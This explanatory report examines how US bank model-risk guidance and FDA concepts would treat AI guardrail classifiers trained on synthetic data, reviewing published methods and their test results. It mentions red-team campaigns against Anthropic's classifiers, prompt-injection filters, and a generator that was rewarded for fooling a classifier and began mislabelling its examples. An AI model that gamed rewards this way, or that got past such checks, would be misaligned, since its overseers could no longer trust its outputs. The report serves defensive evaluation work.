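# How bank, medical device and similar validation rules would judge AI guardrails trained only on synthetic data

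## Guardrails, synthetic data and what validation means

A guardrail is a separate filter around an AI system. It checks incoming messages or outgoing answers against a policy, and allows, flags or blocks each one. Companies add guardrails because the language model inside a chatbot (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more) has only general safety training, while a business usually has its own rules. Many developers now train these filters on examples that other AI models wrote and labelled, with little or no data from real users. Banks and medical device makers work under older rules and guidance about checking a model before anyone relies on it. It is unclear what those rules would require of a filter trained only on artificial examples, or whether the evidence developers publish today would meet them.

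Two hypothetical filters illustrate the problem. The first blocks personal investment advice from a retail bank's chatbot. It checks each draft reply before the customer sees it, 100,000 of them a day, and about 1 in 1,000 breaks the policy. The chatbot may explain what an index fund is, but it may not tell a customer that someone of her age and savings ought to buy one. Real banks draw a similar line. CommBank (2026), an Australian bank, lists financial advice on regulated products among the things its Companion assistant does not provide. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* reports a warning from Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), that personal recommendations from a chatbot could blur the boundary between guidance and regulated advice. Over 98 million people, about 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022,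 according to *Chatbots in consumer finance* from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

The other filter belongs to a symptom assistant that patients use directly. It checks what the patient types for signs of an emergency, such as chest pain that spreads to the arm. The policy forbids the assistant to continue with routine advice once such signs appear, so a message containing them counts as "policy-breaking" even though the patient has done nothing wrong. When the filter flags a message, the assistant stops and tells the patient to get urgent help.

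### Rules, classifiers and judges

*SoK* (2025), a review of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), classifies the guardrails as rule-based, model-based or based on a large language model (LLM). The same classification works for most other guardrails.

A fixed rule is a list of forbidden words or patterns. The bank could block every reply that contains "you should invest". Anyone can read such a rule, and running it takes almost no computation, but it would miss "a fund like this suits people in your position" and wrongly block "nobody here can tell you whether you should invest". *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) lists frequent false alarms and poor adaptability among the weaknesses of existing guardrails, including those that rely on blacklists.

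A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that has learned from labelled examples to sort messages into allowed and forbidden. It typically gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the score above which to block. Chua and colleagues at Singapore's Government Technology Agency built one of their classifiers from a model with 33 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; large chatbots have many billions). It processed about 2,200 prompts a minute on a single modest graphics card. At that speed, it would take about 45 minutes to check a day of the bank's replies.

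OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier never receives the policy itself as an input. The classifier has to infer the policy from whatever separates the examples labelled unsafe from those labelled safe. Whoever writes and labels the examples therefore in effect writes the policy that the filter enforces. This matters for validation because any difference between that policy and the bank's official document will show up only in the filter's decisions.

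The remaining form is a language model acting as judge. It receives the policy and the message together and returns a verdict, often with its reasoning. Changes to the policy take effect at once, without retraining. The drawback is that judges need a lot of computing. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computing for this sort of safety reasoning. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its judge models. Its systems combine the two, with small classifiers picking out the content that a judge then reviews.

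Synthetic data matter most for the classifier, because it learns its task only from examples. A fixed rule needs no training, and a judge can work from a prompt alone, although developers can also tune one on synthetic examples.

### Why builders write their own examples

Chua and colleagues wanted a filter against off-topic requests to a chatbot, such as a request for Python code to a bot that answers questions about healthcare policy. They needed it on the day the chatbot opened, when there would be no traffic to learn from.

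Violations are still scarce after launch. At the bank's rate of 1 in 1,000, someone would have to read around 500,000 replies, or five days of traffic, to collect 500 that break the policy. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) faced this shortage at JPMorgan Chase when they built guardrails for a financial search engine and a customer-support chatbot. Their paper, *Fence*, reports that human labelling at the necessary scale is slow and often too expensive. A language model can write 500 violations in an afternoon, and another 500 when the policy changes.

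Real training data also raises privacy problems, since chat logs hold account details and symptom reports are health records. The FCA's *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), written by an expert group the regulator convened, treats privacy as a central reason for using synthetic data, though it warns that some risk can remain when artificial records closely imitate real ones. Medicine also has a shortage of representative patient data. *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI*, from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, describes research on supplementing patient datasets with artificial ones. Training a guardrail only on synthetic data is more ambitious, because it attempts to replace real data entirely.

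### What "entirely synthetic" means

Synthetic data are examples created artificially rather than recorded from real use. For guardrails, they are mostly text from a language model. A language model also writes every chatbot reply that the bank's filter checks, in the laboratory and in service, but the replies it writes for actual customers are real data.

Official definitions of synthetic data vary, and Duke University (2025) doubts that every organisation will agree on one. The FDA's glossary, which is educational and not binding, covers data "partially or fully generated" by computation, so a patient record with a few altered values could qualify. The FCA group defines synthetic data more narrowly, as artificial data that copy the statistical properties of real data and leave out the private information. This requires real data, but a bank that has not yet opened its chatbot has none to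 copy or compare against. The group also allows for data that do not derive from an existing dataset, and suggests documenting, justifying and reviewing the expert knowledge behind them. For a guardrail, that knowledge is in the policy and in the instructions to the generator, the AI model that writes the examples.

A synthetic-data guardrail, in the strict sense, is one for which AI models wrote and labelled every training example. The labeller is the person or machine that decides whether an example breaks the policy. The origins of both the text and the labels therefore need checking, and published projects are less uniform than their descriptions suggest.

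The most common complication is that developers often show the generator a few sample messages, called seeds, to convey the subject and style. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) set out to train guardrails "purely" from synthetic data, given a policy and a few unlabelled examples. For two customer-service policies, the seeds were ten transcripts that they had generated themselves. For a filter that detects health advice, they took 20 items from an existing dataset. In each case the classifier then learned from 1,000 generated examples, so the guardrails meet the strict definition. However, the 20 items still influenced which topics the generator covered, and the 200 test items came from the same dataset, which makes the test somewhat easier than one using messages from an unfamiliar source.

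*Fence*, by contrast, trains its off-topic filter on a mix of real and synthetic queries. Lakara and colleagues took 250 harmless queries from production data, used them as seeds, and then put the same queries into the training set with 250 generated violations. Half of the training text is therefore real, and someone first had to judge it harmless. Because every harmless example came from a person and every violation from a machine, a classifier could also do well in training just by recognising machine-written prose, which would not work on real messages.

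Suppose instead that the bank has a year of old chat logs and uses an AI model to label them. The labels are artificial, but the text comes from real conversations between customers and the chatbot, so a filter trained on these logs is not a synthetic-data guardrail. Its weak point would be wrong labels, whereas fully synthetic data can also contain unrealistic language.

A guardrail can still count as trained only on synthetic data if people wrote its policies, because a policy is not a training example. Chua and colleagues defined misuse, thought up edge cases and wrote the instructions by hand, then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to produce more than two million pairs of prompts. They also mention human checks to weed out poor examples. If people only delete examples, the remaining set is still entirely AI-generated, but if they correct labels, they are labelling data and the set no longer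 meets the strict definition.

"Entirely" synthetic has to refer to the last stage of training, the one that teaches the policy. The generator itself learned from human writing, so if earlier training counted, no text from a language model would be synthetic. Most classifiers also start from models trained on human writing; both *Fence* and *BARRED* adapt general-purpose language models. The generator's earlier training still affects the examples it produces. According to *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), a model asked only for "unsafe" examples produces text that reflects its own safety training rather than the policy in question. Asked for unsafe replies from a bank's chatbot, it might well produce offers to help with fraud but leave out friendly tips about a pension fund, which the bank's policy might also forbid.

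### Test data and validation

A guardrail trained only on synthetic examples can still be tested on real ones. *Fence*, whose training set is half real, sets a good standard by testing only on real queries with human labels. Mazza and Levi used a synthetic test set and a human-curated one for each task. Their best health-advice filter was right on 99% of the synthetic items and 89% of the human-curated ones. The two sets differ in more than origin, so the ten-point difference is not a clean measure of the distribution gap (the difference between synthetic examples and the messages met in real use). Still, a reader who saw only the 99% figure would think better of the filter than one who saw both.

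"Validation" means different things in machine learning and in regulation. In machine learning, a validation set is usually a batch of examples that developers use during training to choose between versions of a model. *Fence* uses a partly synthetic validation set to check the model every ten training steps and keep the best version. The FDA calls such examples tuning data, and avoids the word "validation" for them because it has a specific regulatory meaning. According to the FDA's glossary, test data for medical products should be independent of both training and tuning data. A score of 95% on the validation set is therefore a result from development, and a supervisor would not call it validation.

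Regulators use "validation" to mean checking, before and during use, that a model works as intended for its stated purpose. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, describes validation as evaluating whether models perform as expected, including their reliability and limitations. Validation generally takes place before a model is first used, and one component is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened in the real world.

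That comparison needs a reference standard, the best available truth to score the answers against. For the bank, this would probably be the judgement of compliance staff who read the replies, and they will sometimes disagree. For the symptom assistant, clinicians could read each message and say whether it contained warning signs, or researchers could find out what was actually wrong with the patient. If the filter missed a heart attack that the patient described as indigestion, that would count against it under the second standard but perhaps not under the first.

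### The error rates

The miss rate is the share of policy-breaking messages that the guardrail lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Lowering the blocking threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so the right threshold depends on the harm each causes. At the bank, a miss means a customer receives advice the bank should not have given, and a false alarm means a customer gets no answer to a fair question. In the symptom assistant, a miss could lead to a death, while a false alarm sends a worried person to hospital unnecessarily.

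Research papers more often report recall and precision. Recall is the share of violations caught, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged messages that break the policy, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all messages that break the policy. Prevalence is 0.1% at the bank but was 23% (46 of 200 messages) in the off-topic test set of Lakara and colleagues, so a precision figure from a test like theirs would not apply to the bank.

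Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even more misleading. On those 200 messages, the small language model behind *Fence* scored 77% before training, the same as a filter that let everything through. After training it scored 76%. But macro F1, which gives the harmless and the violating messages equal weight, rose from 0.44 to 0.66, so the filter had learned something that its accuracy didn't reflect. At the bank's prevalence, a filter that never blocked a reply would be 99.9% accurate.

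## How guardrails are trained on synthetic data, and how they were tested

A developer with a policy but no user traffic can build a filter by asking a language model for examples that comply with the policy and examples that violate it, checking their labels, training a small classifier on the examples that pass, and testing the result. The published methods differ mainly in how they check the examples and what they test on. Test data ranges from more text by the same generator to a month of live traffic, so a score of 0.99 in one paper can be weaker evidence than 0.66 in another.

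In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi write that all these methods have difficulty producing examples that are both diverse and faithful to the policy. A language model given the same request a thousand times tends to return variations on a few typical answers, and it sometimes mislabels what it writes. For the bank's investment-advice filter, the set would lack diversity if it held only a thousand versions of "you should buy this fund". A more varied set would still be unfaithful to the policy if it labelled general remarks about spreading risk as forbidden advice.

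### Two earlier methods

The off-topic detector by Chua and colleagues, first posted in November 2024, relies on many varied training examples. Each example pairs a system prompt (the developer's instructions to a chatbot) with a user's message, and a label records whether the message falls within the chatbot's task. GPT-4o wrote the examples from instructions that varied the chatbot's field and the length and language of the messages, and that included random words to push the model away from its usual answers. Each label is based on whether the instructions asked GPT-4o for an on-topic or off-topic message.

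The team used about 17,000 of the two million pairs to train and tune two small models: a bi-encoder, which reads the system prompt and the message separately, then compares them, and a cross-encoder, which reads them together. On 17,201 held-out pairs from the same generator, the cross-encoder reached an F1 score of 0.99 and the bi-encoder 0.97. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, also scored 0.97 when simply asked for a verdict, while a basic measure of similarity between the two texts scored 0.59.

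The cross-encoder did worse on text that GPT-4o had not written. On 29,635 pairs written by Llama 3.1, a Meta model, its miss rate rose from about 1% to 6%. On three outside collections of harmful prompts, each paired with a random synthetic system prompt, it missed between 17% and 26%, while the bi-encoder missed between 1% and 14%. The bi-encoder also did better on a fourth outside benchmark, of jailbreaks. The cross-encoder had beaten the bi-encoder on GPT-4o's text, so a developer with only that test would have picked the filter that did worse on all four outside benchmarks. These benchmarks are an odd test of an off-topic filter, however, because most off-topic messages are harmless. The three harmful collections also contain almost no acceptable messages, so a filter that flagged everything would have had a miss rate of zero on them.

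Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used the detector internally since September 2024. Operators typically set the blocking threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, according to Chua and colleagues, who recommend retraining on real messages once some are available. They report no error rates from live use.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a 300-million-parameter classifier whose training started with more real data. Language models paraphrased and extended examples from human experts and public safety datasets into as many as a million new queries, half safe and half unsafe. The original datasets stayed in the training mix, so the classifier was not trained only on synthetic data.

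One of their four public test sets, ToxicChat, comes from real conversations between users and a chatbot. Adding 100,000 generated queries to the training data raised the F1 score there from 0.49 to 0.59, but adding a million raised it only to 0.55. The team then discarded generated queries that did not resemble real validation examples, which raised the score from 0.55 to 0.77. The largest gain depended on real examples for comparison, which a bank would not have before launch.

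The team also tried reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. They rewarded the generator when the classifier got its example wrong, hoping this would produce harder examples. But mislabelled examples earned the reward too. The generator began writing unsafe text when asked for safe text, and vice versa, so the classifier's correct answers were counted as errors. The classifier's F1 score on ToxicChat stayed at 0.57 after one round of this training and fell to 0.47 after two. A classifier trained on the cleaned datasets without these extra examples had scored 0.69.

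The version that Ilin and colleagues carried forward scored higher than the best earlier system on WildGuard, a partly synthetic benchmark (0.85 against 0.76), but lower on ToxicChat (0.57 against 0.67) and OpenAI's moderation dataset (0.62 against 0.81). Its small lead on HarmBench means little because that set contains only unsafe prompts.

### Checking labels by debate

*BARRED* (April 2026) addresses diversity before generating any examples. A model reads the policy and a few unlabelled samples, then lists the dimensions along which cases can vary. For the bank, one dimension might be how a reply refers to the customer's circumstances. The model then lists many possible values for each dimension, each with a probability, which brings out unusual values as well as obvious ones. To make an example, the program picks a dimension, a value and a label at random, and the generator writes a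 case that fits all three and lies close to the border between allowed and forbidden.

A debate then checks the label. One copy of the model, the advocate, argues for the intended label and never changes its position. Two judges, one lenient about what counts as a match and one strict, give verdicts and can revise them in a second round. The example enters the training set only if both judges accept the intended label. Otherwise the generator rewrites it using their objections, and the program discards it after a set number of failures. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini performs every step, from listing the dimensions to judging.

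One of the test policies forbids a customer-service agent from disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees. When prompted for a harmless example, the generator wrote a reply that listed the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected it, and the rewritten reply gave only the locations of service centres. Without the debate, a clear violation would have entered the training set as an example of good behaviour.

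Mazza and Levi removed the debate to measure its effect on faithfulness. On a task they do not name, accuracy on human-curated items was 85% with the debate, 58% without it, and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own examples. If that test set was balanced, the two lower figures are little better than chance. The comparison is good evidence that unchecked examples train a poor filter, at least on that task. It does not show how many wrong labels survive the debate, because Mazza and Levi do not report how often a person would overrule an accepted training label. Because every debater is the same model, the debate would not catch a misreading of the policy that all the copies share.

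The rewriting can also remove hard cases. For the health-advice policy, the generator produced an answer that described the symptoms of several kinds of conjunctivitis, with the label "not advice". One judge objected in both rounds that such details could influence a reader's health decisions. The rewritten answer named the kinds of conjunctivitis but left out the symptoms. A filter for this policy needs to learn whether a list of symptoms counts as advice, and the rewriting removed an example that would have taught it that.

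Mazza and Levi tested diversity by varying how many values the generator could draw on, with five runs at each setting. As the number grew, accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The share of test items that matched at least one value also rose, although an AI model judged the matches. Both measure coverage of the benchmark, but live traffic might contain cases that neither the generator nor the benchmark includes.

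*BARRED* uses one generator, whereas *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 open models, each of which writes pairs of risky and harmless examples with similar wording so that the filter cannot rely on vocabulary alone. The similar wording matters because, according to *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, simple requests often yield harmless examples that are too mild to challenge a model, and training on them makes it refuse too much.

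### *BARRED*'s results

Mazza and Levi used 1,000 examples for each of four policies to train GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and several versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared these filters with larger OpenAI models that received the policy as a prompt, and with two ready-made evaluation models, gpt-oss-safeguard and Glider. The trained GPT-4.1-nano did best overall. The table compares its accuracy with that of GPT-5-mini, which wrote the training data.

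| Policy | Human-curated test items | Trained GPT-4.1-nano, synthetic test | Trained GPT-4.1-nano, curated test | Prompted GPT-5-mini, synthetic test | Prompted GPT-5-mini, curated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect a user who repeats a message | 158 | 93% | 96% | 90% | 94% |
| Keep employees' GPS locations private | 112 | 98% | 87% | 98% | 87% |
| Follow instructions when writing a plan | 164 | 98% | 93% | 93% | 92% |
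| Detect health advice | 200 | 99% | 89% | 94% | 73% |

Training greatly improved GPT-4.1-nano, which scored 52% on the curated repetition and plan tests beforehand. On curated items, the trained model clearly beats GPT-5-mini only for health advice. The two tie on privacy, and the trained model leads by about three dialogues on repetition and about two plans on planning. A small filter that matches its teacher is still useful because it costs less to run, but the paper's claim that its models "consistently outperform" the alternatives is too strong.

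GPT-5-mini also did much better on the synthetic privacy and health items than on the curated ones, although it had no extra training on synthetic examples. The synthetic tests came from a process similar to the one that produced the training data, and a person verified every item. Human checking removes wrong labels, but it does not make the remaining items harder or more like real messages.

"Human-curated" means that people selected and labelled the items, but machines wrote much of the text. The two dialogue tests adapt the DynaGuard benchmark. An early abstract from that project, by Bruss, Panda, Goldstein and others, describes a pipeline that produces synthetic datasets for training and evaluation. The benchmark supplied 34 cases for the repetition rule and 22 for the privacy rule, and Mazza and Levi added the rest with human labels. In the plan test, an annotator created the 82 violations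 by inserting faults into AI-written plans that had followed their instructions. None of the four tests used traffic from a live service.

### Making examples look real

*Fence*, from July 2026, focuses on making synthetic queries realistic. Lakara and colleagues adapted the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces imitations and another tries to distinguish them from real examples. Their generator receives a definition of the guardrail and some safe queries from real use, and writes unsafe queries, either from scratch or by altering the safe ones. A discriminator model receives one real and one synthetic query, labels which is which and gives reasons for the labels. An optimiser model then collects the features that led the discriminator to the right answer and those that led it to the wrong one, and uses them to rewrite the generator's instructions. The cycle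 repeats until it reaches a set limit or further changes stop helping.

The discriminator never checks whether a query breaks the policy, so *Fence* has no equivalent of the *BARRED* debate. A harmless query generated by mistake would enter the training set labeled as a violation. This may matter less for off-topic questions than for something like investment advice, where violations are harder to tell from permitted queries.

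Because the safe queries were real and the unsafe ones synthetic, harmfulness was a reliable clue to which query was synthetic. During development, when the team let the optimiser rewrite the discriminator's instructions as well, those instructions soon changed from judging style to looking for harm. The team then froze them. Using the same models to write both the safe and unsafe queries, as *SingGuard-NSFA* does, would remove that clue from the filter's training data.

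Lakara and colleagues built two filters by training Gemma-3-1B, a Google model with a billion parameters. The off-topic filter was trained on 500 queries. The filter against prompt injection (messages that try to override a chatbot's instructions) was trained on 1,000, including 500 generated attacks, half specific to the application and half general. The team also trained Nomic, a small text-comparison model, on the same data, and prompted GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model available to them, to do both tasks.

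On 581 real prompt-injection test queries, 114 of them attacks, the Gemma filter reached a macro F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for Nomic and 0.73 for GPT-5.2. On the 200 off-topic queries, the Gemma filter scored 0.66, compared with 0.54 for Nomic and 0.45 for GPT-5.2. Repeating the cycle also produced better results than a single pass through the generator, which gave 0.86 for prompt injection and 0.45 for off-topic queries.

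The off-topic score of 0.66 and the accuracy of 76% together imply that the filter caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 acceptable ones. Missing roughly half of the violations would be hard to defend at a bank. The same calculation suggests that GPT-5.2 caught only about 2 of the 46. A capable general model probably did this badly because the prompt was poor or because it left out local conventions that the labels follow. Lakara and colleagues had another language model write the prompts, which they considered the fairest arrangement, but a bank choosing between the two approaches would first have its compliance staff write and refine the prompt.

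### Constitutional Classifiers

The most prominent filters of this kind in a live product protect Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how these filters are trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their policy is a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted subjects. A language model without the usual safety training writes questions and answers on each subject as training examples. Other steps translate, rephrase and disguise these examples, and remove any refusals.

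According to the published account, the training data were mostly synthetic. Sharma and colleagues also used a pool of harmless examples from outside contractors, which contained no production data. They do not publish the size of the training set or the proportion that machines wrote, so outsiders cannot tell how much the filters depend on the contractors' examples. Adding generated examples of permitted subjects to the contractors' pool improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. After training, the team set the blocking thresholds partly on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

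No version in the 2025 paper passed both of its main tests. About 183 active attackers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to break the prototype, which was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of their reports showed answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a working product.

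An improved version, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations. It blocked over 95% of a set of machine-generated attacks, whereas Claude without the filters refused 14%. Versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as judges did less well. However, the human attackers had not attacked the improved version, which enforced a different constitution. The team also chose the improved version's thresholds partly by how well they performed on the attack dataset, so the 95% figure is somewhat optimistic.

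The filters had a low average false alarm rate, but they wrongly flagged 26% of questions on a difficult chemistry benchmark, compared with 1.5% on an easier benchmark. Legitimate questions close to a forbidden subject are the most likely to be wrongly flagged, and a random sample of traffic contains few of them, so a low average can hide the problem.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, kept the synthetic-data method and put one system through both kinds of test. A low-compute check on Claude's internal activity screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Human attackers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the system. They found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight target questions. The team ran one of its other tests only on exchanges from attackers whose work had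 never been used for training, so some human-written attacks had probably entered the training data by this stage.

The system also ran in shadow mode on live traffic throughout December 2025, recording its decisions without acting on them, and flagged 0.05% of that traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from the earlier paper, but they measured 0.073% for a previous-generation system themselves, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. They also suggest that training data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers.

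A flag rate counts correct blocks and false alarms together and leaves out misses. At the bank, where 100 of the 100,000 daily replies break the policy, a filter that flagged 0.05% of replies would stop at most 50 of those 100. A low flag rate is reassuring for Anthropic because requests for help with weapons are presumably very rare. Evidence on misses has to come from the attackers' attempts, which show how the filter performs against determined people but not how often ordinary users get a forbidden answer by accident.

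### What each method was tested on

| Method | Real data used in development | Test data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic detector, Chua and colleagues | None before launch | Synthetic text from GPT-4o and other models; outside harmful prompts paired with synthetic system prompts | F1 of 0.97 to 0.99 on GPT-4o's text; miss rates of 1% to 26% on the harmful prompts |
| Synthetic data with reinforcement learning, Ilin and colleagues | Expert-written seeds and public datasets, including real conversations | Public benchmarks, one of them made up of real conversations | F1 of 0.57 on real conversations before reinforcement learning and 0.47 after two rounds |
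| *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi | 20 items from an existing dataset for health advice; generated or AI-written seeds for the other tasks | Synthetic items checked by people; human-curated items, many with machine-written text; no live traffic | 87% to 96% accuracy on curated items, 93% to 99% on synthetic ones |
| *Fence*, Lakara and colleagues | Real safe queries, which make up half of the training set | 581 and 200 real queries with human labels | Macro F1 of 0.92 for prompt injection and 0.66 for off-topic queries |
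| Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues | Harmless examples from contractors; real chat logs for setting thresholds | Human attackers for the prototype; generated attacks and 5,000 real conversations for the improved version | No full set of answers for attackers, but 44% of traffic refused; later 95% of generated attacks blocked and refusals up 0.38 points |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues | Same recipe, probably with some human-written attacks | About 1,700 hours of human attacks; a month of live traffic | One serious weakness found; 0.05% of live traffic flagged; miss rate in ordinary use unknown |

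## Whether bank supervisors would treat a guardrail as a model

A bank's model validators would investigate the basis for test scores like these only if the bank counted the filter as a "model". Under current US guidance, a small classifier probably counts, while a keyword list and a language model acting as judge do not. The guidance is not binding, even for the filters it covers.

### The guidance and its legal force

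For fifteen years the main US document on model risk was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve developed in 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026 the three agencies replaced it with revised guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. A vendor that still advertises a guardrail as "SR 11-7 compliant" is therefore citing guidance that is no longer in force. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, issued the new guidance to national banks and withdrew several older documents, including an examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

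SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that depends heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. The guidance would probably not cover a local bank that only rents a chatbot.

The agencies state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or "unsafe or unsound practices", that stem from poor management of model risk. "Unsafe or unsound practices" is a long-standing legal test that lets US supervisors act on imprudent conduct even when it breaks no specific rule.

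If the bank never validated its investment-advice filter, an examiner could not criticise the bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. If the filter then let thousands of customers receive advice that the bank had no right to give, the examiner could act on the breach of law, and the lack of validation would help explain how it happened. Without such an incident, the examiner would have to argue that relying on an unvalidated filter for 100,000 replies a day is itself unsafe or unsound.

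That argument probably became harder to make in August 2026, when the OCC and FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit reviews of past activity (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A hundred improper replies a day could harm many customers without threatening the finances of a bank with $30 billion in assets. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

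### Four filters against the definition

The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates from input data. They leave out simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use. In footnote 3, they also exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", but confirm that the principles apply to other AI models.

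A keyword list that blocks any reply containing "you should invest" is a deterministic rule with no statistical theory behind it, so it is not a model. The case is less clear if a program picked the 200 phrases that best separate forbidden replies from permitted ones, because the design then rests on statistics and the exclusion for rule-based software may no longer apply. But that list still returns only a match or no match, which is hard to call a quantitative estimate, so it probably isn't a model either. A bank could therefore leave the scope of the guidance by replacing its classifier with a cruder keyword list, which would probably let more advice through.

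The small classifier fits the definition much better. Its input data are the words of the chatbot's reply, and its output is a score between 0 and 1. Its method is statistical, because training adjusts the parameters until the scores fit a sample of labelled examples, on the assumption that the same pattern holds for new messages. The agencies do not define "complex", and a bank might fairly call a formula with ten word counts simple, but it would have difficulty saying that of a network with 33 million parameters.

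The exclusion for rule-based software without statistical theory doesn't fit the classifier, because nobody wrote the classifier's rules. The bank might still call it deterministic software, since the same reply always gets the same score, but that alone doesn't meet the terms of the exclusion. The score is also an estimate, good or bad, of how likely the reply is to break the policy. The bank might argue that the output is a decision to block and not an estimate, but that decision comes from comparing the score with a threshold.

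The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and fines and compensation are financial consequences. That weakens a better objection, that a chatbot filter deals with conversation rather than money. The agencies also had a separate statement on model risk in anti-money-laundering compliance systems from 2021 until April 2026, so this kind of guidance has covered compliance systems before.

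Footnote 3 is harder to apply, because the agencies do not define generative AI either. Lakara and colleagues trained two models, Nomic and Gemma. Nomic cannot generate text, so the filter built on it is clearly non-generative. Gemma can, but the filter built on it only sorts messages. That filter is outside the guidance if "generative" describes how a developer built the model, but inside if it describes what the model does for the bank. The same uncertainty applies to the GPT-4.1-nano filters in *BARRED* and Anthropic's classifiers built on Claude Haiku.

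The second reading makes more sense. The agencies excluded generative AI because it is new and changes quickly, whereas sorting messages into allowed and forbidden is an old statistical task. The first reading has some support, since a filter built on a language model may inherit some of its weaknesses, including a tendency to follow instructions hidden in the text it is checking. But a filter with those weaknesses needs more testing, so they are hardly a reason to exempt it from validation.

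A language model acting as judge is generative on either reading, because it generates its verdict as text. If asked for a score from 0 to 100, it would give a quantitative output but still generate it the same way. Footnote 3 therefore excludes the judge from SR 26-2. The agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover, so the bank still has to decide how to test the judge.

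Some guardrails, such as OpenAI's, combine a classifier with a judge. If the classifier flags 95% of violations and the judge blocks 90% of those, the system stops 85.5% of all violations. A bank that validated only the classifier, the part within the scope of SR 26-2, would record 95% and overstate how many violations the system stops.

The last case is a classifier inside a chatbot that the bank buys from a vendor. The principles of SR 26-2 apply to vendor products, including complete models, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret, so buying a classifier does not take it out of scope. Buying it as part of a chatbot might, because the chatbot is generative and the agencies do not explain whether a bank should assess a product as one system or part by part. The part-by-part reading is more sensible, because treating the product as one system would exempt a classifier that the guidance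 would cover if the bank had bought it alone. Under that reading, the bank would have to ask the vendor what its "built-in safety protections" are, since they could be a keyword list, a classifier, a judge or some mixture.

| Guardrail | Fits the definition of a model? | Excluded as generative AI? | Probable status under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | No, it is a fixed rule | Does not arise | Outside |
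| Small classifier trained on synthetic text | Yes | No, though a bank could dispute this if it is built on a language model | Inside |
| Language model as judge | Doubtful, because it returns a written verdict | Yes | Outside; the bank's own controls apply |
| Classifier in a vendor's chatbot | Yes, if the bank assesses it separately | Only if the bank treats the whole chatbot as one system | Inside |

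### Whether synthetic training data change the answer

Whether the classifier counts as a model does not depend on who or what wrote its training examples. The definition concerns what a method does with its input data, and the input to the bank's filter is the chatbot's reply. Footnote 3 excludes generative models, but not other models trained on their output. A classifier trained on 1,000 replies from a language model works the same way as one trained on 1,000 replies that compliance staff collected from old logs. If training on synthetic examples took a model out of scope, a bank could exempt a credit model by training it on artificial loan records, which the agencies are very unlikely to have intended.

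A bank would have a better argument for exclusion if the generator kept working after launch, rather than finishing before the filter goes into service, as it does with an ordinary training set. For example, an AI agent might study the filter's mistakes, write new examples and retrain the filter every night without anyone's approval. The filter would then be part of a larger arrangement that is both generative and agentic, and the word "system" in the definition would give the bank some basis for excluding the whole arrangement.

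The origin of the data affects how risky the model is. The agencies list a model's assumptions, the quality of its inputs and constraints on data among the factors behind its "inherent risk". A filter trained only on generated messages depends on the assumption that they resemble real ones. Sound practice under SR 26-2 also includes looking at risk across models that share data or methods. If a bank uses one generator to produce training examples for its filters against investment advice and tax advice, both filters may miss the same unusual phrasing.

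### Materiality

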